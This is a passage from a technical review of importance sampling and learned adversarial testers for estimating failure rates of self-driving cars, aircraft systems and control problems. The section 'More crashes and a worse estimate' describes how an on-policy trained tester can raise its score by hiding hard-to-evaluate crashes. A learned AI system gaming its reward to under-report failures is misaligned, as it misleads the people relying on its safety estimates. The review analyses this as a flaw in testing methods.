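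The theorem assumes that the critical variables are independent of the others, but in traffic the choice of attacker depends on what all the vehicles have just done. The formula is therefore more useful for guiding design than for predicting how many runs a test will need. The proof that the weighted estimate is right on average does not rely on this assumption.

### The 2021 results

Feng and colleagues tested two simulated cars. The formula car used the same two formulas as the surrogate, but with different settings. For example, it was set to follow 1.2 seconds behind the car ahead, instead of the surrogate's 1.5 seconds. The network car used a neural network that had learned to drive fast, along with a rule against manoeuvres that would cause an immediate crash. In natural traffic, the formula car crashed about once in 513,000 miles and the network car once in 1.54 million.

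The tester adjusted only 1.7 per cent of manoeuvres by vehicles near the formula car and 1.5 per cent near the network car, or 6.51 and 5.43 per mile. A 400-metre run therefore averaged only one or two adjustments, which limited how much the weights could vary.

Even so, the network car crashed in 4.6% of adversarial runs, almost 290,000 times its natural rate. Feng and colleagues distinguished five types of crash, and after weighting, the rate of each agreed with natural testing to within the precision of the test. Two of the types made up nearly all the crashes. For another, the adversarial test gave a rate of 3 × 10⁻¹¹ per run, while the natural test recorded none. These results are consistent, because at that rate the 141 million natural runs that the network car needed would have less than a 0.5% chance of producing such a crash.

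The table gives the number of runs needed to reach a relative half-width of 0.3. Feng and colleagues' main results come from one adversarial test of each car. They also repeated the test ten times for each of three natural shares and averaged the number of runs.

| Test | Formula car | Network car |
|---|---|---|
| Natural traffic | 43,900,000 | 141,000,000 |
| Adversarial, one test | 87,400 | 23,200 |
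| Adversarial, average of ten, ε = 0.1 | 185,000 | 9,400 |
| Adversarial, average of ten, ε = 0.3 | 152,000 | 2,270 |
| Adversarial, average of ten, ε = 0.5 | 114,000 | 6,010 |

In the single tests, adversarial traffic needed about 500 times fewer runs than natural traffic for the formula car and about 6,000 times fewer for the network car. On average, it needed 240 to 390 times fewer for the formula car and 15,000 to 62,000 times fewer for the network car. By chance, the single test showed a larger reduction than average for the formula car and a much smaller one for the network car, so only the order of magnitude is worth quoting.

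Some of this variation probably comes from the stopping rule. A test ends when its observed half-width falls to 0.3, which can happen early if no heavily weighted crash has occurred yet. At 0.046 crashes per run, 2,270 runs produce only about 100 crashes, so one more heavily weighted crash could change both the estimate and its apparent precision.

The best natural share was 0.5 for the formula car and 0.3 for the network car. Feng and colleagues attribute the difference to the surrogate's errors, which vary from car to car, and recommend 0.5 as a safe choice. Chance may also explain part of the difference, since each setting had only ten tests. The choice of share affected testing time much less than the switch from natural to adversarial testing did. On 500 processor cores, natural testing of the formula car took 19 hours, while adversarial testing took three to six minutes at every share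 tested.

Surprisingly, the saving was much larger for the network car, even though the surrogate uses the same formulas as the formula car. A surrogate has to identify correctly which manoeuvres are dangerous, and having a design similar to the tested car's does not seem to be what makes it useful.

### Learning from the few steps that matter

The 2021 tester used the same natural share at every critical moment. In their 2023 paper, Feng and colleagues instead trained a neural network to decide how aggressive to be in each state. Reinforcement learning improves a network by giving each action credit or blame for what happened later. This makes training difficult because almost all the actions in a typical run have no effect on whether the car crashes, so the credit or blame they receive is noise.

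Their solution, *dense reinforcement learning*, removes the irrelevant steps from the training data. A state is *uncritical* if every action leaves the chance of failure the same, so that r(s,a) = v(s). The failure-conditioned policy already behaves naturally in these states. The method deletes them and joins up the remaining critical states, so that credit for a crash goes directly to the last action that mattered, then to the one before it, and so on. In practice nobody knows exactly which states are uncritical, so Feng and colleagues use a deliberately cautious estimate of the chance of a crash within the next second. This will keep some irrelevant states but should not delete a relevant one.

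Deleting uncritical states has been proved to leave the average training update unchanged and never to increase its variance. If the steps contribute equally to the noise, the variance falls in proportion to the share of steps kept. This condition is plausible early in training, when the network's outputs are still close to random and ordinary training gets stuck.

To compare dense training with ordinary training, Feng and colleagues first set the network an easier task, making the car crash. The network controlled the eight nearest vehicles on a three-lane highway and chose among the 33 manoeuvres for each of them every tenth of a second. It earned 20 points for a crash and none otherwise. Dense training discarded 80.5 per cent of entire runs and 99.3 per cent of all steps. The network learned to cause crashes with dense training but made no progress with ordinary training on the full data.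 In one crash, a vehicle cut in and forced the car to brake, and 2.8 seconds later another vehicle changed lanes from behind and hit the car. Dense training discarded the 28 steps in between as uncritical, so it could link the cut-in directly to the lane change that the cut-in made possible.

### A reward based on variance

A tester that estimates the crash rate needs a different reward, because causing more crashes does not always make the estimate more precise. Feng and colleagues also narrowed the network's role. The criticality calculation still picks the attacker and its hostile manoeuvre, and the network sets only the probability of that manoeuvre, between 0.001 and 0.999. The attacker's other manoeuvres share the remaining probability in their natural proportions.

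Let q be the policy in training and b the *behaviour policy*, which is the policy that controls traffic while the training data is collected. A run without a crash has a reward of zero. A run that ends in a crash has the reward

reward = − p(run)/q(run) × p(run)/b(run)

A run occurs with probability b(run), which cancels the b in the denominator when the rewards are averaged. What remains is

average reward = − (sum over failing runs of p(run)² / q(run))

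The sum in brackets is the part of the variance that depends on q, so the policy with the highest average reward needs the fewest runs, whichever behaviour policy produced the data. A crash never earns a positive reward. Its penalty is small if the tester would produce that run much more often than natural traffic does, and large if the tester would rarely produce it.

### More crashes and a worse estimate

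Reinforcement learning often works *on-policy*, meaning that the policy being trained also collects the data, so b = q. When Feng and colleagues trained their tester this way, it caused more and more crashes as training went on, but its estimate of the crash rate was too low. Their *off-policy* version kept the behaviour policy fixed throughout training, and its estimate agreed with the one from natural testing.

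The formula for the average reward holds for any b, including b = q, so on-policy training optimizes the right objective. It goes wrong because the data no longer contains the crashes that matter most.

In the three-action example, suppose training has pushed the probability of a cut-in up to 0.999. The attacker then brakes hard about once in 10,000 runs and keeps its lane about nine times in 10,000. In a million training runs, the car crashes about 50,000 times after a cut-in, each with a weight of 0.001 and therefore a penalty of one millionth. Crashes after braking or lane-keeping are so unlikely that only about one in 90 batches of that size would include one. In nearly every batch, the average penalty is about 5 × 10⁻⁸, which looks close to perfect, but the true average is 0.011, more than 200,000 times as large. Those batches also don't show that this tester has 177 times the variance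 of natural sampling.

If someone then used the tester to measure the crash rate, it would nearly always give the same low estimate as the tester that always cuts in. The estimator is unbiased, but the heavily weighted crashes that would correct the low estimate occur about once in 90 million runs.

The fixed behaviour policy in Feng and colleagues' solution makes the hostile manoeuvre 1 per cent of the time at critical moments and otherwise acts naturally. In the example, a million runs under this policy would include about ten crashes after hard braking and one after lane-keeping. Each crash has a penalty of around 1,000, so the average per run is 0.011, as it should be. The network doesn't control the traffic that generates its training data, so it can't avoid the crashes and can reduce the penalties only by making q larger for those runs.

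Feng and colleagues also derive the optimal behaviour policy, which is proportional to q*²/q, where q* is the ideal testing policy and q is the policy in training. It concentrates on the runs that q neglects most. On-policy training does the opposite, and they write that this can lead the tester to hide crashes that are hard to evaluate. They did not use the optimal behaviour policy, which would require knowing q*. They found that 5 or 10 per cent would also work in place of 1 per cent.

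The way Feng and colleagues stabilize training may make the problem worse. They rescale the rewards and limit them to between −100 and 100. If the same limit applies on-policy, a type of crash that the tester produces with probability q can lower its average score by at most 100 × q. That penalty approaches zero as q does, so the tester could improve its score by never producing the crash.

Feng and colleagues recognised the underestimate because they already had a natural crash rate to compare it with. A developer without one would have seen the tester produce plenty of crashes and been confident in an estimate that made the car look safer than it was.

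### How much the learned tester saved

On the basic two-lane highway, with runs of 400 metres, the learned tester needed an average of 9.1 × 10⁴ runs to estimate the crash rate, about 2,100 times fewer than the 1.9 × 10⁸ needed in natural traffic. It also gave an accurate estimate for a second car that it had not trained on, with about 1,000 times fewer runs. The weighted results matched natural traffic in overall crash rate, types of crash, speed difference at impact and several measures of near misses.

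Longer runs are a harder test of the method because they have more critical moments and therefore more factors in each weight. The table gives the three-lane results. The distances in the last column are calculated from the number and length of the runs.

| Length of run | Natural runs | Adversarial runs | Saving | Adversarial distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 m | 1.0 × 10⁸ | 4.4 × 10⁴ | 2,300 times | 17,600 km |
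| 2 km | 2.5 × 10⁷ | 1.7 × 10⁴ | 1,500 times | 34,000 km |
| 4 km | 9.4 × 10⁶ | 4.5 × 10³ | 2,100 times | 18,000 km |
| 25 km | 1.7 × 10⁶ | 1.8 × 10³ | 940 times | 45,000 km |

Feng and colleagues chose 25 kilometres because it is about the length of an average one-way commute in the United States. At that length the saving was still large, at 940 times, but it was less than half the saving at 400 metres, and the tester needed about two and a half times the distance. Results for the lengths in between don't follow a steady trend, but the result at 25 kilometres is what one would expect if weights are less stable over longer runs. Dense training removed 99.76 per cent of steps in these long runs but could discard only 8.83 per cent of the runs completely, because nearly every long trip has a critical moment.

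They also simulated a busy four-arm roundabout in Germany, where vehicles interact more than on a highway. Natural testing needed 8.91 million runs, about 2,400 times as many as the 3,760 the learned tester needed.

### When the surrogate is more careful than the car

All these tests depend on a surrogate to decide which moments are critical. In *Adaptive Testing Environment Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles*, Yang, Bai and colleagues (2024) simulated a car overtaking two other vehicles, the nearer of which may pull out to overtake as well. The tested car was driven by the intelligent driver model, but the surrogate had a more cautious driving style. With this mismatch, the estimated crash rate did not converge to the natural rate.

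The likely reason is that the cautious surrogate can escape from situations in which the actual car crashes. It therefore assigns these situations a risk of zero, so the tester doesn't count them as critical and traffic behaves naturally. These crashes then happen only as often as in ordinary traffic, and each one has a far larger weight than the other crashes. Until one happens, the estimate is too low. A natural share does not solve this problem, because these crashes take a long time to appear under natural behaviour.

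A surrogate that is too reckless is less dangerous because the tester wastes runs on situations the car handles easily but doesn't overlook the ones that lead to crashes. When in doubt, it is safer to choose a surrogate that drives worse than the system under test.

Yang and colleagues combined three surrogates, with normal, aggressive and cautious styles, and gave them equal weight. The estimates then converged to the natural rate for all three cars tested, and the method reduced the testing needed by a factor of 27 to 36. They improved on equal weighting by adding a preliminary phase in which the tester learned from the car itself. It favoured actions it had seldom tried or whose observed risk differed most from the surrogates' prediction, then found the combination of surrogates that best fitted its observations. This phase took 35,000 to 49,000 runs, or 1 to 3 per cent of the length of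 the main test, and increased the reduction to a factor of 43 to 46.

One of the three cars was identical to one of the surrogates, so the method should ideally have given that surrogate all the influence, and it gave it 95 per cent. Even with this almost perfect match, the saving was only 44 times, far below the thousands in the highway tests. The thousandfold savings depend on the traffic situation as well as the method, so a developer can't assume them in a new situation.

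The proof that the learning phase converges assumes that at least one surrogate identifies each situation that is dangerous for the car. Combining surrogates makes this more likely, but they would still miss a weakness in the car that none of them shares. Software that fails in ways no human-like driving model does could easily have such a weakness.

Yang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Intelligent Resilience Testing for Decision-Making Agents with Dual-Mode Surrogate Adaptation*, correct the surrogate's predictions during the test. They train a neural network on a surrogate's past failures to predict failure from a run's starting state. The tester draws most starting states from those with a predicted risk above a threshold and the rest from the natural distribution. At regular intervals, it retrains the network on the results so far. If there are too few results, it adjusts the influence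 of several existing models instead. Retraining can make the network forget what it learned earlier, so Yang and colleagues limit how long each round lasts.

They report that the method finds failures more efficiently across different systems and that the natural share guarantees complete coverage of the failure states. That guarantee applies only if the test runs indefinitely. In a limited test, a failure that the network does not predict occurs at only a fraction of its natural rate.

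### A real driving system with a human surrogate

Simple research programs drove the cars in the studies so far. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to complete driving software in city traffic and uses a model of ordinary human driving as the surrogate. *Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies the method to Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system, in a simulation of the University of Michigan's Mcity test site. The estimated crash rate was 3.01 × 10⁻³ per mile, or one crash in about 330 miles, which is about 1,000 times the rate for human drivers.

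A surrogate that drives like a human is much more careful than a car with this crash rate, so the mismatch is in the dangerous direction. It matters less here than it would for a safer car, because natural simulation would need only about 10,000 miles to measure such a high crash rate with a relative half-width of 0.3, and even a small share of natural behaviour will reveal failures this common. For a car as safe as a human driver, the same check would take about 10 million miles. A bad surrogate therefore becomes harder to detect as driving software improves, because the comparison that would reveal it requires more miles.

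Readers also can't easily tell how much protection the natural share provides in this test. Liu and colleagues describe a weighted average of natural and critical behaviour, like the one from 2021, but give its balancing parameter as 3,000, which can't be a share because a share must lie between 0 and 1. Their formula doesn't show how the parameter becomes a probability, so readers can't work out the largest possible weight.

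### How strong the check is

Agreement between a weighted estimate and the natural crash rate is good evidence that the weights are correct and that the tester did not neglect any common type of crash. The on-policy tester and the mismatched surrogate both failed this check, so it can detect real faults.

The natural test limits the precision of this check. In 2023, Feng and colleagues ran 234 million natural runs for the main comparison, but at a crash rate of 1.58 × 10⁻⁷ these contain only about 37 crashes, which gives a margin of error of about plus or minus 27 per cent. An adversarial estimate that was a fifth too low could easily pass. The tester that always cuts in could also pass, since its estimate is 18 per cent too low. A type of crash that makes up 5 per cent of the total has a 15 per cent chance of not appearing among 37 crashes.

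Agreement for one car also does not guarantee agreement for another. The check is practical only for cars that crash fairly often or take little computing time to simulate, but the method is most useful for cars that crash rarely and take a lot of computing time. A developer who relies on the method for a safer or more complex system is assuming that the surrogate's errors are no worse for that system than for the cars that were checked.

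The check only compares simulated tests with each other. By "unbiased", Feng and colleagues explicitly mean that the adversarial test has the same expected result as their simulated natural traffic. *TeraSim* (2025), which describes the simulator that Liu and colleagues used, also claims unbiased estimates, with the same qualification. The adversarial and natural tests use the same natural distribution, so comparing them can't reveal an error in it. Neither test covers perception failures, a limitation that Feng and colleagues acknowledged for the 2021 environment.

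In 2021, they compared 20,000 kilometres (about 12,400 miles) of their simulated natural traffic with recorded driving and found that speeds and the gaps between vehicles matched closely. That distance is far too short to compare crash rates, because the cars they tested crashed once in hundreds of thousands of miles. They still describe the formula car as about as safe as a human driver, because real drivers on US highways average 479,000 miles between accidents. This comparison is only meaningful if the simulated traffic is as dangerous as real traffic, which the match in speeds and gaps does not establish.

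Liu and colleagues compare simulated crash rates directly with recorded ones. In their simulated natural traffic, human-driven vehicles crash 2.93 × 10⁻⁶ times per mile, against 3.00 × 10⁻⁶ in Michigan's crash records for 2016 to 2021. They conclude that the simulation is realistic, but much of the agreement results from how they built it. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a traffic model fitted to ordinary driving may not reproduce real crash rates, because crashes are so rare in the data. They therefore make simulated drivers occasionally overlook a nearby vehicle, and adjust the frequency of these errors over several rounds until the mix of crashes matches the records. To find out whether the simulation can also predict crashes, they would have to compare it with records not used in the tuning, such as those from another city.

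## Learned sampling policies on aircraft, pedestrian and control problems

The highway testers took their risk estimates from a surrogate, but another group of methods, most of them from Stanford University, learns the risk by running the system under test. The goal is again the failure-conditioned policy, which depends on v(s), the chance of failure from each state. Since v(s) is unknown, each method has to approximate it.

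### Working backwards on a grid

Corso, Lee and Kochenderfer calculated v almost directly for a simulated car turning left from a side road onto a two-lane road. They described each car by its position, speed, lane and turn signal, and divided position and speed into 15 values each, which gives 900 states per car. With one other car on the road there are 810,000 joint states, few enough for dynamic programming, but with four other cars there are 5.9 × 10¹⁴.

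They therefore split the five-car scene into four pairs, each made up of the car under test and one other car, and solved each pair separately. A neural network then combined the results:

estimated v(s) = w₀ × v₀ + w₁ × v₁ + w₂ × v₂ + w₃ × v₃ + w₄ × v₄

Here v₁ to v₄ are the solutions for the pairs, and v₀ is an extra estimate that the network learns from scratch, in case none of the pairs describes the situation well. The w's add up to 1 and change with the state, so the network can rely on whichever car matters most at that moment. To train it, the researchers ran the tester in the full scene and moved the estimate for each state towards what happened next. A safe run counted as zero, and a crash as the importance weight of the remaining steps.

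| Tester | Crash rate, two cars | Crash rate, five cars |
|---|---|---|
| Natural | 0.8% | 0.11% |
| All actions equally likely | 5.0% | 3.3% |
| Cross-entropy method | 0.9% | 0.27% |
| Dynamic programming | 16.7% | 22.2% |

If v were exact, every run that could end in a crash would end in one. The 16.7 per cent for two cars probably reflects both the coarse grid and starting positions from which no crash is possible.

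This experiment only counted crashes, and the researchers left estimating the natural failure rate to future work. One of their shortcuts would interfere with that estimate. Four cars with seven actions each have 2,401 joint actions, so the tester lets only one car do something unusual at each step, which leaves 28. The tester therefore never makes two cars misbehave at once, and if real drivers can do so, a weighted estimate would leave out the resulting crashes.

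### Replacing the grid with a neural network

*A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Rare Event Estimation* (Corso, Kim and colleagues, 2022) does not use a grid, and it does estimate the failure rate. Its test case is an inverted pendulum, a rod that a controller balances upright while random twisting forces disturb it for 20 steps. The rod can fall left or right.

At first there is nothing to learn from, because almost no run fails. The researchers therefore counted the worst runs in each batch as failures, even if the rod stayed up, and tightened the definition over time until it matched the real one. They tried two ways of learning:

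- The *policy-gradient* method raises the probability of every action in a failing run, in proportion to the run's importance weight.
- The *value-based* method trains a network to predict action risk. The prediction at each step has to match the average prediction for the next step, and a run that has ended counts as 1 or 0. The sampling policy then follows from the formula p × r / v.

The next table gives the average error over ten tests of 50,000 runs each, as a fraction of the true failure probability of 1.96 × 10⁻⁵. Each column is for a different number of sampling policies trained together.

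| Method | One policy | Two policies | Four policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural sampling | 1.03 | – | – |
| Cross-entropy | 0.52 | 0.25 | 0.34 |
| Policy gradient | 0.51 | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| Value-based | 0.56 | 0.30 | 0.34 |

With one policy, all three learned methods were wrong by about half. The policy is a Gaussian (a bell curve) over possible forces, so it has only one peak in any given state. When the rod is upright, a push in either direction can start a fall, but a policy with one peak has to favour one direction. In a second version of the problem, the forces came from a fixed list of five. This kind of policy can give a high probability to a strong push in both directions, and the policy-gradient error with one policy was only 0.22.

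Training two policies fixes most of the problem. After each batch, the method assigns every run to the policy most likely to have produced it and updates each policy only on its own runs, so one policy specialises in left falls and the other in right falls. This worked less well for the value-based method, in which neither policy specialised in one direction. The researchers suspect its reuse of old runs was the cause.

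Adding the natural distribution as a defensive mixture did not help. On average, 50,000 natural runs would contain about one failure, so the share of that budget sampled from the natural distribution will usually contain none. Both learning methods also failed in early trials with high-dimensional actions, which rules them out for many realistic problems.

### SPAIS, step by step

Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer designed *SPAIS* (state-dependent proposal adaptive importance sampling) for longer runs and larger actions. It works as follows.

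1. **Start from natural behaviour.** Two small neural networks take the current state and give the centre and spread of a Gaussian over the tester's next action. Before the test, the researchers train them to imitate the natural distribution.
2. **Run a batch.** The tester drives a set of complete runs with the current policy, and stores each run's importance weight and how close it came to failure.
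3. **Soften the boundary.** A smooth curve replaces the yes-or-no definition of failure. A run exactly at the threshold counts as half a failure, and one that falls short by 0.05 on the researchers' scale counts as 0.0067. Near misses can therefore guide the learning.
4. **Accept or reject whole runs.** SPAIS keeps a set of runs that should come to resemble natural failures. Each new run competes with one of them. The score of a run is its importance weight times its softened failure value. If the new run scores higher, it replaces the old one. If it scores half as much, it does so with probability one half, and so on. This is the *Metropolis–Hastings* rule, a standard way of drawing samples from a distribution whose total probability is unknown.
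5. **Refit.** The networks adjust so that the actions in the kept runs become more likely. The method then returns to step 2.
6. **Estimate.** At the end, SPAIS calculates the usual weighted estimate from the true failures in all the batches.

The policy-gradient method scales each run's influence by its weight, so one run with a very large weight can dominate an update. In SPAIS, every kept run has the same influence. A failure that the current policy rarely produces has a high score, so it is hard to replace and stays in the set, where it shifts the policy towards similar failures.

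The softened boundary affects only the training, and the final estimate uses the real definition of failure. The estimate is unbiased because a Gaussian gives every action some probability. But if the policy's Gaussian has less than half the variance of a Gaussian natural distribution, the weights of extreme actions can grow so fast that the variance of the estimate is infinite. Lorek, Nowak and colleagues (2026) warn in *Robust Importance Sampling for Rare Events via Constrained Gaussian Mixtures* that covering every failure region doesn't prevent this, so they restrict their sampling distribution to keep the variance finite. They add that even a finite variance doesn't guarantee a stable result from a fixed number of runs. SPAIS neither restricts its sampling distribution in this way nor mixes in a fixed share of the natural distribution.

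### Four test problems

The researchers tried SPAIS on the pendulum and three larger problems. In the crosswalk problem, a car approaches a pedestrian, and the tester controls the pedestrian's movement and the errors in the car's perception of the pedestrian. In the aircraft problem, a collision-avoidance system advises the pilot to climb or descend, and the tester sets the vertical speed of an intruding aircraft. In the last problem, an F-16 is diving towards the ground, and its automatic recovery system has to level the wings and pull up. The tester adds errors to the orientation and rotation speeds that the system reads.

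| Problem | Failure probability | Steps | Numbers chosen per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 1.96 × 10⁻⁵ | 20 | 1 |
| Crosswalk | 5.90 × 10⁻⁵ | 100 | 5 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 2.23 × 10⁻⁵ | 40 | 1 |
| F-16 ground avoidance | 6.59 × 10⁻⁵ | 200 | 6 |

The reference failure probabilities come from 10 million natural runs of each problem. Each method then had ten tests of 50,000 runs. The errors below are again averages, given as fractions of the reference probability.

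| Method | Pendulum | Crosswalk | Aircraft | F-16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural sampling | 0.81 | 0.28 | 0.54 | 0.74 |
| Cross-entropy | 0.53 | 0.22 | 0.26 | 1.13 |
| Policy gradient | 0.47 | 0.41 | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| SPAIS | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.18 | 0.09 |

SPAIS had the smallest error on every problem, and on the F-16 it was the only method with an error below 70 per cent. The F-16 tester chooses 1,200 numbers in a run, so this result is the best evidence that a learned policy can keep weights under control over many steps. The policy adds most of its error to the roll angle just before the aircraft starts to pull up, which delays the manoeuvre.

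The exact figures deserve less confidence than the ranking. Ten million natural runs of the pendulum contain only about 200 failures, so the reference has a standard error of about 7 per cent, and the comparison cannot show an error smaller than 0.06. There were also only ten tests. Natural sampling had an error of 0.28 on the crosswalk and 0.74 on the F-16, although each should produce about three failures in 50,000 natural runs. Delecki and colleagues report at least a twofold reduction in variability compared with the other methods, but for the aircraft the improvement over cross-entropy was only from 0.26 to 0.18.

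The policy-gradient baseline may also be weaker than necessary. Its pendulum error of 0.47 is close to the 0.51 that Corso and colleagues reported in 2022 with one policy, but they reduced the error to 0.10 by using two. SPAIS is therefore only slightly better on the pendulum than the best version of its predecessor. Nobody ran that version on the other three problems in this comparison.

### Settling on one kind of failure

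The cross-entropy tester in these experiments learns one distribution of forces for each step and uses it regardless of the pendulum's state, including which way it is leaning. If the tester pushed left and right equally often, the pushes would mostly cancel, so it has to favour one direction consistently to make the pendulum fall. In the SPAIS experiments, it pushed only in the negative direction and found only one of the two kinds of fall, and its estimate was 54 per cent too low.

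A policy that depends on the state can push the rod further in whichever direction it is already leaning. The first small random wobble decides the side, and the policy amplifies it. One Gaussian is then enough to produce both kinds of fall, and SPAIS learned this behavior. The single policy-gradient policy also depended on the state but still collapsed onto one side, so the outcome also depends on how the policy learns.

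Repeating the test would not have exposed the error, because the cross-entropy estimates varied by only about 5 per cent of the true value between tests, and those of the single policy-gradient policy in 2022 by 2 per cent. An engineer who ran ten such tests would get nearly identical results and conclude that the system fails half as often as it does.

The aircraft case is less clear. The cross-entropy tester favoured intruders approaching from below, while SPAIS sampled approaches from above and below equally. The cross-entropy estimate was 18 per cent too low on average, but single tests varied by about 50 per cent. Perhaps the tester still produced an occasional collision from above, with a weight large enough to raise that test's estimate. The visible disagreement between tests is at least a sign that the estimate may be unreliable.

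### Generating whole runs at once

Later methods use more flexible models than a Gaussian. A *diffusion model*, the technique behind many image generators, learns to turn random noise into realistic examples step by step. *Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (Delecki, Schlichting and colleagues, 2024) introduces *DiFS*, in which a diffusion model generates the full sequence of disturbances before the run starts. The method runs these sequences, keeps the ones that came closest to failure, retrains the model on them, and repeats.

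The tester no longer reacts during the run, though the system under test still does. The tester doesn't need to react if the starting state is fixed and the disturbances are the only source of randomness, because the disturbance sequence then determines the whole run.

To judge variety, the researchers measured *coverage*, the share of known natural failures that have a generated failure close by. On an F-16 problem like the one above, DiFS covered 98 per cent, compared with 34 per cent for a cross-entropy method with two Gaussians. On a simulated lunar lander, DiFS covered 88 per cent, while the cross-entropy method found no failures. Collecting the lander's natural failures for this comparison took 2 billion runs, or 520 days on one processor core.

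*Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Wang, Schlichting and colleagues, 2025) extended the method to varying starting states, for a car crossing a junction while a second car approaches. When the second car came from the south, 1 natural run in 690,000 ended in a collision. The diffusion model raised this to 21 per cent, while the cross-entropy method again found no failures. When the second car came from the north, the diffusion model's failure rate was 0.48 per cent, only about six times the natural rate. When it came from the west, the model covered 43 per cent of the known failures. Wang and colleagues note that a model sometimes has to produce fewer failures to cover more kinds of them.

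*Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (Warner, Eddy and colleagues, 2026) also applies DiFS to the planning software of a commercial self-driving truck. The tests had another vehicle cut in front of the truck and added noise to that vehicle's perceived position. The truck had no collisions in 2,000 natural runs, but nine in 300 runs with DiFS.

None of these three studies uses the generated failures to estimate the natural failure rate. For the truck, 2,000 runs without a collision show only that the natural rate is probably below 0.15 per cent, and the nine DiFS collisions don't narrow that range. An importance weight requires the probability with which the tester generated each run, which DiFS does not calculate. A *normalizing flow*, another kind of generative model, does. *Enhanced Importance Sampling through Latent Space Exploration in Normalizing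 Flows* (2025) uses one to estimate failure probabilities for a robot, a car and an F-16.

Diffusion models can also provide estimates if the method tracks weights while generating each sample. *Steering Diffusion Models to Rare Events with Sequential Monte Carlo* (Subedi, Reichelt and colleagues, 2026) does this by adjusting the weights at every denoising step and copying the most heavily weighted samples. The resulting estimate is unbiased with respect to the diffusion model's own distribution. On a climate model, the method took 9 to 1,413 times less computation than plain sampling for events with probabilities of 10⁻³ to 10⁻⁵. Using it for a self-driving car would first require a diffusion model that reproduces how often the car really fails.

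### Much rarer failures

Failures in the SPAIS tests are much more common than in real safety-critical systems. Corso and colleagues note that such a system may fail with a probability of only 10⁻⁹, which is 20,000 to 66,000 times rarer. Measuring this probability to within 10 per cent would take 10¹¹ natural runs. Matching the precision of the pendulum reference would take 2 × 10¹¹, or about 140 years on one core at the speed of the lunar lander simulation. A developer therefore could not check a learned tester against natural runs as these researchers did, and it would be much harder to detect that a tester had missed half the failures.

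One way around this is to use a problem with a known answer. *Failure Analysis of Autonomous Systems with RL-Guided MCMC Sampling* (Lipkis and Agogino, 2025) simulates a drone whose altitude changes at random over five steps and which fails if it drops 15 metres. A formula gives the exact failure probability, 9.85 × 10⁻¹². The method uses reinforcement learning to find a likely failure, then uses *Markov chain Monte Carlo* (MCMC) to make small random changes to it, accepting or rejecting each one much as SPAIS does. It does not use importance weights.

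The probability estimate uses a gradual series of distributions that starts with natural behaviour and ends with failures only. At each point in the series, the average distance from failure gives the rate at which the logarithm of the total probability falls, and adding up these changes gives the logarithm of the failure probability. With about 10 million runs, the estimate was 8.6 × 10⁻¹², with a standard error of a factor of 1.8. Plain sampling would need about 100 billion runs to see one failure. Over 1,000 repeats, the estimates tended to err on the side of caution by being too high, typically by a factor of about 1.5 if the standard error is similar.

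This drone has no working controller, so its failures have a very simple structure. Lipkis and Agogino's second drone has a controller, but a programming error stops it from correcting the drone's position along the diagonals. Ten million natural runs produced no failures, while the MCMC method produced a large set of failures that followed those diagonals. Lipkis and Agogino did not report a failure probability for this second drone, and there is no exact answer to compare an estimate with.

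*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) uses importance sampling to estimate probabilities as low as 10⁻⁹ and has independent reference probabilities for more than 300 events. The events are rare language model outputs, which the tester makes more likely by changing the model's weights. The method therefore requires access to the system's internals, which testers do not have in a black-box test of a car or an aircraft.

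## Simulations that count the failures found

Many experiments count failures, such as the number of simulated encounters in which the tester could bring two aircraft too close together, or the share of runs in which the tested car crashed. They do not estimate how often the system would fail in ordinary use. Counting is much easier because it needs no importance weights and often no natural distribution, but the count depends on the tester, the starting situations and the length of the search as well as on the system.

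### Adaptive stress testing

Adaptive stress testing looks for the most likely run that ends in failure. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) illustrates why likelihood matters with an oncoming car that swerves into the tested car's lane at the last moment. A tester can nearly always cause a crash like this, and engineers learn little from it.

They treat the search as a reinforcement learning problem in which the tester's score has three parts:

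- At each step, the tester receives log p(a|s), the logarithm of the natural probability of its action. A rare action therefore costs more than a common one.
- If the run ends in failure, the tester receives a fixed bonus, which can be zero.
- If the run ends without a failure, the tester loses points equal to the miss distance, such as the smallest distance between the two aircraft.

Adding the logarithms amounts to multiplying the probabilities, so the failing run with the highest score is the most probable failing run. The miss distance is useful early in the search, when no run has failed yet and the tester needs to know which runs came close to failing.

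The penalty for missing a failure has to be large enough that runs without a failure don't score higher than runs with one. Suppose the bonus is zero and the logarithms in a failing run add up to −40, which is about the value for one of the failures Lee and colleagues found. A more ordinary run whose logarithms add up to −10, and which misses a failure by 20 units, would score −30 and so rank above the failing run. Measuring the distance between aircraft in feet would avoid this problem here, because aircraft that avoid a near miss stay at least 100 feet apart, so the run loses at least 100 points.

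The aircraft software in these tests was a compiled program that kept its internal state hidden, so the tester could not read the state or return to it directly. Lee and colleagues solved this by controlling the simulator's random numbers. A *seed* is a number that sets a random number generator, and the same sequence of seeds always reproduces the same run. The tester chooses one seed per step, using a method called *Monte Carlo tree search*:

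1. Start from the initial state and follow the tree of seed sequences tried so far. At each point, prefer seeds that have led to high scores, with an allowance for seeds that have had few tries.
2. From time to time, try a new seed instead. In the aircraft tests, a point in the tree that had been visited 100 times would have about 25 seeds.
3. On reaching a point outside the tree, add it to the tree and finish the run with random seeds, which produces natural behaviour.
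4. Use the run's score to update the average for every seed along the path, and remember the best run so far.

Every action is therefore a draw from the natural distribution, and the tester only chooses which draws to build on. This works well for failures that develop from several slightly unusual actions, because the tester can keep one and look for the next. It works less well for a failure that needs a single one-in-a-million action, because in a search of 2,000 runs the tester tries only about 320 seeds even at the first step.

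If the simulator exposes its state, the tester can use ordinary reinforcement learning to choose the disturbances directly. Lee and colleagues mention a study by Koren, Alsaif and others that used deep reinforcement learning to stress-test self-driving cars.

### Near misses between aircraft

Lee and colleagues tested prototypes of ACAS X, a collision-avoidance system that the US Federal Aviation Administration was developing to replace the existing one, TCAS. Both systems instruct pilots to climb, descend or hold their vertical speed. The tester controlled what the simulated pilots did when they had no instruction. They always obeyed instructions, but with a delay of five seconds for the first and three seconds for later ones.

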